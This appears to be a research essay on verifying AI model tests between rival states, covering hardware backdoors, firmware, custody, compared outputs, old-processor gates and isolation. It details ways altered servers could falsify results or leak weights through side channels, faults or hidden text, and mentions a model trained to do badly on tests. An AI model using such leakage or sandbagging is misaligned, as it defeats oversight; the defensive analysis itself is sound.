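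Export controls have weakened some of these restraints. A vendor that no longer expects to sell to the rival state has less revenue to lose there. Controls can also lead to special models, such as the RTX Pro 6000D, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. If a chip goes to only one country, the vendor can alter it without exposing customers elsewhere to the alteration. The states should therefore choose a model with many customers across many countries, including the vendor's own.

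The states could also choose a vendor according to what each of them fears. If the vendor comes from the model owner's country, the owner has less reason to fear a leak, and the evaluating state has more reason to fear false results. If it comes from the evaluating state, the reverse is true. Because a leak is permanent and the states can repeat a suspicious test, it is probably better to buy from the model owner's country and give the evaluating state the larger share of units to take apart.

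An American model would then run on American chips and a Chinese model on Chinese ones, perhaps from Huawei. Baker and colleagues make the opposite choice for their trusted clusters because they rely on the walls around the hardware to stop leaks.

A vendor in a third country would remove the most obvious advantage, but some dependencies would remain. Harack and colleagues note that the supply chain for leading chips spans several countries and that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print their circuits. The states would have to ask which government could pressure each supplier, as well as where the vendor is based.

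### What comes in after the first shipment

The states may guard the first delivery carefully and then let someone bring in a replacement disk unchecked. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to return whenever the operator wants to change or replace hardware, and for random checks and inspections that the other side demands. These visits could be frequent. If 5% of GPUs failed each year, a single rack of 72 would need three or four replacements a year.

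**Spare parts.** Once the spares from the original draw run out, the states have to order more from a vendor that knows who the customer is and which part they need. The vendor may also have changed the design, in which case the first laboratory results would no longer apply. The states should buy more spares than they expect to need, or plan to end the tests when the spares run out.

**Repairs.** Technicians shouldn't repair a tray inside the site if they can replace it whole. A repair brings in tools and diagnostic software, and gives someone a good reason to take the cover off. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices could log when they are switched off, so that inspectors can ask about any unexplained gap. Such a log would be useful for servers too, if both states trusted it.

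A broken part may have held the weights, so the model owner will want to destroy it immediately. The evaluating state may want to examine it first, because a sudden failure could be a sign of tampering. Under a warranty, the part would normally go back to the vendor, but the states should not allow this. They could keep the part on site under two locks until the tests end, then destroy the memory together and let both laboratories examine the rest.

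**Firmware updates.** An update may fix a known vulnerability, but it may also introduce a new one that only the vendor's government knows about. A server on an isolated network can safely skip many updates, because most attackers can't reach it. If an update is necessary, the states should use the version released to all customers and refuse any version written specially for the site. They should wait a few months if they can, and test the update on a spare before installing it.

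**Cables.** Cankaya notes that the transceivers on an optical link, which turn light into bits, need a sophisticated processor of their own. A replacement can therefore contain a small computer with access to all the traffic. Plain copper cables are easier to check where the distance is short enough to use them, and the states can afford to cut open many more cables than servers.

**Replacement disks.** A disk also has its own processor and firmware, so an altered one could keep a copy of the weights in an area the server can't see. The copy is useless to a thief while the disk stays inside, so the most important rule is that no disk ever leaves intact. This rule must also apply to disks that bring in the model or the tests, even though each state will see its own disk as harmless.

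The table covers opportunities to alter the hardware before and after the first shipment. "Home state" means the state where the vendor or relevant supplier is based.

| Opening | Party it favours | Best available check | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the chip's design | Home state | Joint review of the design files, if the vendor opens them | A deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake |
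| Accidental flaw in the design | Whichever state finds it first | Public research and a widely used model of chip | Flaws that one state keeps secret |
| Altered mask at the foundry | State with influence over the foundry | Imaging of random samples, and whistleblowers | A change that a vetted group makes and the laboratory misses |
| Altered doping | State with influence over the foundry | Observers during production | No dependable check on finished chips |
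| Altered package or board | Any party with an accomplice at the plant | Random draw and teardown | One altered unit outside the sample |
| Malicious firmware with a valid signature | Home state | Direct reading, compared with older copies from other customers | A change sent to every customer, or hidden in permanent code |
| Withheld signature or revoked certificate | Home state | Joint signing keys, and certificates saved in advance | Dependence on the vendor for repairs to the firmware |
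| Spare parts | Home state, once the original spares run out | Spares from the first draw under joint seal | Later parts made for a known customer |
| Repairs | The state that influences the technician | Replacement of whole trays with both states watching | Faults that someone causes in order to force a replacement |
| Broken parts leaving the site | Evaluating state, or the vendor's home state | Joint storage, then joint destruction of the memory | Data in a component nobody thought to destroy |
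| Firmware updates | Home state | Only general releases, after a delay and a trial on a spare | A hole that the trial doesn't trigger |
| Cables | The state that influences the supplier | Copper where possible, and many samples cut open | An altered transceiver outside the sample |
| Replacement disks | Evaluating state for theft, model owner for false results | Disks from the sealed spares, none of which leaves intact | Altered firmware that interferes with the tests |

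## Arrangements that need less trust in the hardware

The states have no dependable way to check for several of these alterations, so they may prefer to arrange the test to limit the harm an altered server can do. They could bring separate servers, run the most sensitive steps on very simple processors, make some of the chips together, or isolate the servers so that no information can get out. Each option has drawbacks, and most of them help one state much more than the other.

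### Each state brings its own servers

The most detailed plan for separate hardware is in Cankaya's working paper. He designed it for inspecting a rival's AI data centre. Devices on the network cables record hashes of the traffic, and the other state later picks some of those records to check. The checking takes place in a small closed facility at the data centre, perhaps with only three racks. Computers there process one state's secrets and produce a result for the other, much as they would at a jointly guarded site. Adapted to testing a model, the design would work like this:

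1. The model owner, the evaluating state and a third party each install their own servers, with different suppliers and different software. Each set has its own isolated enclosure.
2. The weights and test questions arrive as light in an optical fibre. Splitters send the same light to all three sets.
3. Each set runs the whole test separately.
4. More splitters copy the outputs, so that each party's own computer can compare them. Nothing leaves unless they match.
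5. The result passes through a relay that the model owner controls. The relay turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, and sends it on at a time of its own. This removes anything hidden in the light's colour or timing.
6. Another splitter returns a copy to the evaluating state's computer, which checks that the relay changed nothing. Both states then receive the result.

The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. The states can make a link one-way by putting only a laser at one end and only a light sensor at the other. These optical parts and the enclosures are all that both states have to trust.

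The evaluating state can believe the result because its own servers produced it. The other sets of servers mainly protect the model owner. The evaluating state's servers hold the weights and could be rigged to hide some of them in the output, but the owner's servers also calculate what the output should be. If anything had been added, the outputs would not match and the result would not be released.

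Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to work on AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rivals could both trust. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. He wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, but says securing a supply chain takes years even when only one country's security agencies have to trust it. His best evidence comes from nuclear arms control, where researchers had failed after three decades to build mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal chips.

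Few states can make leading AI chips at home, however, so the evaluating state may not have any that it trusts. Cankaya proposes having a small trusted computer control fast commercial hardware. The small computer passes on the test questions but not the answers that the other sets gave, so an altered GPU can't simply copy the expected answer.

Comparing outputs helps much less if every set uses GPUs from the same vendor. A backdoor that made the model refuse dangerous questions would change all the answers in the same way, so the outputs would still match. Cankaya acknowledges that the sets must not share vulnerabilities.

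### When the results disagree

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a model fails if it gives dangerous help on more than 50. The model owner's servers count 49 dangerous answers, and the evaluating state's servers count 52. The model passes on one set of servers and fails on the other, so the result does not leave the site.

Outputs can differ even if nobody cheated. Computers round their results as they go, so the order of a sum can change the total. In a common 16-bit format, 65,504 − 65,504 + 1 equals 1 if the chip works from left to right. If it adds the last two numbers first, rounding removes the 1 and the total is 0. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short multiplication for which NVIDIA's A100 GPU returns 0.0020 and its L40S returns 0. A tiny difference can change one word of an answer, and every later word depends on the earlier ones.

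Most of these differences are repeatable, according to Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. He ran models on ordinary, unmodified software and got identical outputs, down to the last bit, when he kept these conditions the same:

- the model of GPU
- the exact weights
- the way the work is divided among GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU processes together

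The exceptions came from "atomic" additions, in which parallel parts of a calculation add to a total in whatever order they finish. In his tests, this affected only some models with weights compressed to integers.

The states could therefore investigate the mismatch by first checking that both sets used the same files and batch sizes. They would then find the first word at which the two answers differ, give both sets the same text up to that point, and run the calculation again. Finally, each state would use its own ordinary CPUs to simulate each type of GPU, including its rounding. If the simulation predicts both outputs, rounding explains the mismatch. If it predicts only one, the other set is faulty or altered, and the states should take it apart.

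This is partly possible today. Badash and colleagues used a CPU to reproduce exactly the matrix multiplications of three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Cankaya imitated the main building blocks of Qwen3 4B, a small language model. For one block, all 71 million values he compared were correct. His estimates for a much larger model imply that an efficient imitation of one 600-token answer would take a large server CPU at least 74 seconds, not counting the prompt.

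But he reports exact matches only for GPUs older than NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. His program also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. He expects adding them to be straightforward. For a set built on Huawei chips, somebody would first have to work out how those chips round numbers. Different chips are less likely to share a backdoor, but their results are harder to compare. The states could avoid many disputes by comparing only the final pass-or-fail result, and by agreeing to treat a count close to 50 as inconclusive.

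### Deliberate faults

Either state could also cause a mismatch on purpose. The evaluating state's servers hold the weights and can't send them out, but they can spoil a run, and people outside will notice that no result has arrived. Cankaya counts this as a leak of one bit per fault. One bit could be enough to reveal whether the model contains information about a particular secret weapon.

He proposes that the states investigate if the number of faults exceeds a limit. If they run 100 tests and tolerate up to five faults, there are about 79 million possible patterns of faults, which could carry roughly 26 bits. That is far too little for a model's weights, but it could answer 26 yes-or-no questions about them. The details of a fault can leak more. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a response of 8,000 tokens can carry about 13 bits in the choice of where it breaks off. The states should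 therefore announce only that a run produced no result, at a fixed time, and investigate inside the site.

The model owner can block bad results by making its servers return a different result whenever the model fails, and passing the mismatch off as a fault. The agreement should therefore treat a model without an agreed result as one that hasn't passed. The third party's servers can help to show which set is at fault, but a result should be released only if all three sets match. Otherwise the evaluating state and a friendly third party could release stolen information over the model owner's objection.

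### The custody that separate servers still need

Each state can choose, ship and test its own servers. A state doesn't need a joint draw or the other state's escorts, because it is openly the supplier and its rival assumes the equipment is compromised. It still has to keep its rival away from the crates, so a customs officer who takes a crate into a closed room is as much of a problem as before.

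The joint work moves to the splitters, fibres, enclosures and power supplies, which are much easier to check than a GPU. Cankaya wants the optical parts to be quick to swap, so that either state can demand one at any time and take it to a laboratory. Both states also have to watch the installation, because one unrecorded cable could bypass the arrangement. Cankaya lists secure installation and a secure power supply among his open questions.

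The evaluating state can't take its servers home afterwards because they have held the weights. Cankaya describes a way to wipe a machine by filling its memory with random data and then asking it to return randomly chosen parts. If it returns the right data and has no spare room, the weights can't still be there. He estimates that wiping a group of servers would take tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their drives. But drives can have hidden spare capacity, so it would be safer to destroy them.

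With three sets, a test that needs eight servers would require 24, and the slowest set would determine how long the test takes. The model owner also has to put its weights on machines it assumes are hostile, so the design depends on good isolation.

### Simple and old processors

The information barrier that Britain and Norway built was simple by modern standards, but Princeton researchers have built a much simpler one. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its MOS 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, whereas modern processors have billions.

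They expected that rivals could more easily trust a 1970s chip such as the 6502, for two reasons. It has so little computing power that adding a usable backdoor would be extremely difficult, and its makers could hardly have planned to defeat an inspection device that nobody had designed yet. Enthusiasts have since photographed the 6502 and worked out its complete circuit, so inspectors can compare a chip with the known design.

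The device measures the gamma rays from an object, sorts them into 12 energy bands and compares the totals with those of a trusted object. Kütt and Glaser used cobalt-60 as the trusted object, and cobalt-60 with a weak caesium-137 source added as the false one. They measured each object 150 times, for two to three minutes each time, and the two sets of results were clearly separate. The program took up only about 4,000 bytes.

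A 6502 can't run a large AI model. If the model needs 200 billion operations per token, a chip doing one operation per tick of a 1 MHz clock would take more than two days to produce one token, and a 6502 is slower than that. The chip can also directly access only 64 kilobytes of memory, and the model might need 2 terabytes.

It could, however, control what goes in and out. Suppose two sets of servers each produce 1,000 answers of 600 tokens, stored at four bytes a token. A device that reads 20,000 bytes a second, the highest rate at which the Apple could in theory record gamma rays, would need about four minutes to read both copies. It could then light a green lamp if they match and the model passed. It could also mark multiple-choice answers itself. Free-text answers would probably need another AI model to mark them, and the old chip would have to rely on that model's marks.

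Other options fall between a 6502 and a GPU. Cankaya describes a research prototype called TrustGuard, in which a small chip repeats a larger processor's arithmetic before any output leaves. The small chip's design is only 3,543 lines of code, short enough for a formal mathematical check.

A simple gate protects the model owner by letting out only a lamp's colour, and it assures the evaluating state that nobody changed the result on the way out. It doesn't show whether the servers' answers were true. Custody is easier for the gate, but no easier for the servers behind it. The states could buy hundreds of old chips such as the 6502, draw a few for the gate and destroy many of the rest to inspect them. The 6502's features are large, so they are far easier to photograph than those of a GPU.

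They would still need evidence that the chips are old. Manufacturers still make the 6502, and a forger could put a modern chip in an old package. Kütt and Glaser planned to study ways to confirm a chip's age or origin, and the use of high-resolution X-ray microscopy to check its circuit.

### Making some of the chips together

Joint manufacture would deal with the vendor problem because both states could watch the hardware from the design stage onwards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for a small part of the machine, the "guarantee processor". This is the security processor that Aarne and Petrie had in mind for an internationally supervised factory. An enclosure around the processor and the AI chip would wipe the secrets stored in both if anyone tried to open it. The processor would encrypt whatever leaves the chip and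 sign statements about what the chip had done, such as the result of a test.

Anyone would be able to examine the design, and the states would jointly monitor the supply chain. Until that monitoring is in place, inspectors could tear down a sample of existing parts. Changes to the rules the processor enforces could require the approval of several states.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect strong physical security and good verification software to take several years to develop. Early versions might combine existing confidential-computing features with a custom network card that acts as the guarantee processor, and rely heavily on locks, seals and cameras. That would bring back most of the custody problems of commercial hardware.

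They disagree with Cankaya partly about timing. He wants something that states can install soon, while they want research to start now so that better hardware exists later. He also doubts that anyone can show that such a processor has no hidden functions, and more years of work won't necessarily solve that. His view seems more persuasive for a first agreement, though Cankaya and colleagues accept that transparent design and supply chains could add another layer of defence.

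Model testing is one of the more promising uses of joint manufacture because it needs few chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that even prototype quantities could allow tests that several states trust. Two states might be able to supervise the production of a few hundred small processors, even if no foundry would let them supervise a generation of GPUs.

The guarantee processor would partly address both states' fears. If the AI chip beside it is altered and gives false answers, the processor might sign them unless it rechecks the work. It also can't stop the owner from training a model to do badly on tests, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult open problem.

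Joint manufacture adds custody work at the factory and reduces it afterwards. Acceptance testing would be easier because both states would have the design files. An enclosure that wipes its signing key when someone opens it would reduce the need for escorts, if it can resist tampering by a state. It would also have to travel over rough roads without wiping the key.

### Isolation

The trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues propose already rely on isolation. The model owner accepts that a server may be altered and makes sure that no information can leave the room, so it doesn't matter whether a backdoor came from the designer, the foundry or a technician.

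Network cables are the obvious way for data to leave a server, but the server could also signal by radio, through its power supply, or with sound or heat. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from MIRI, the research institute where Cankaya works, proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections in a guarded building. It estimates that the materials would cost less than 1% as much as the computers. The estimate comes from three weeks of research and assumes that a few kilobits per second may still get out.

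At 5 kilobits a second, a 2-terabyte model would take about 100 years to leak. A 100-word test question would take about a second, and a 256-bit encryption key would take a twentieth of a second. Isolation therefore protects the weights much better than it protects small secrets, and it may not be enough for the evaluating state's test questions, which are also on the servers. MIRI was considering a data centre owner who smuggles out the results of forbidden work. For the closed facility where the other state's computers handle the weights, Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter. He therefore wants stricter defences there, which are more practical for three racks than for a whole data centre.

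An altered server could also leak data through the test results. Several words could usually come next in a language model's answer, and the server could choose among them to hide data in ordinary-looking text. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get through even if inspectors rerun the model to check its answers. With 64 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 12,800 bits a second, and leaking a 2-terabyte model would take about 40 years. If nobody checked the answers, the theoretical limit would be about 17 bits per token, and the whole model could be leaked in under three months.

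*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* builds an inspection system on the principle that the better a permitted calculation predicts each output token, the less hidden data the output can carry.

A simpler precaution is to keep the answers inside the site. Baker and colleagues point out that a test that reports only "pass" or "fail" can leak very little information. The drawback is that the evaluating state can't study a worrying answer at home, though its experts could perhaps read selected answers inside the site and leave without notes.

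Isolation does not prevent falsified results. A server can make a dangerous model look safe without sending out anything except the false "pass", which leaves by the approved route. The evaluating state therefore still needs the draw, the escorts and acceptance testing. The model owner can skip most of the search for hidden functions, but it has to help check the enclosures, filters and sensors, and make sure that no part that has held the weights leaves intact.

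### Choosing a combination

| Arrangement | Which fear it answers | Custody it makes lighter or unnecessary | Custody that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate servers with compared outputs | False results, and leaks through the output | Joint draw, joint escort and joint testing of the servers | Each state guards its own servers, and both check the optical parts and installation |
| Simple or old processor at the exit | Leaks through the output, and changes to the result on its way out | Inspection of the gate itself | Everything for the servers behind it, and proof of the old chips' age |
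| Jointly made guarantee processor | Both, in part | Some of the escorting and acceptance testing | Supervision of the factory, and checks on the AI chip |
| Isolation | Leaks | The model owner's search for hidden functions | The evaluating state's full chain, and control of everything that leaves |

For a first test, the best combination is probably separate servers in isolated enclosures, with a simple device that releases only "pass", "fail" or "no result". This would avoid a wait of years for a new chip. The evaluating state would rely on its own servers for a true result, and the model owner would rely on the enclosures and the device to prevent leaks.

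This works only if the evaluating state has AI chips it trusts that are fast enough to run the model. If both states have to buy from the same vendor, a backdoor in the design could falsify every set in the same way. The model owner could still rely on isolation, but the evaluating state would have to go back to the surprise purchase, random draw and teardown, and even these might not reveal a flaw that every chip shares.
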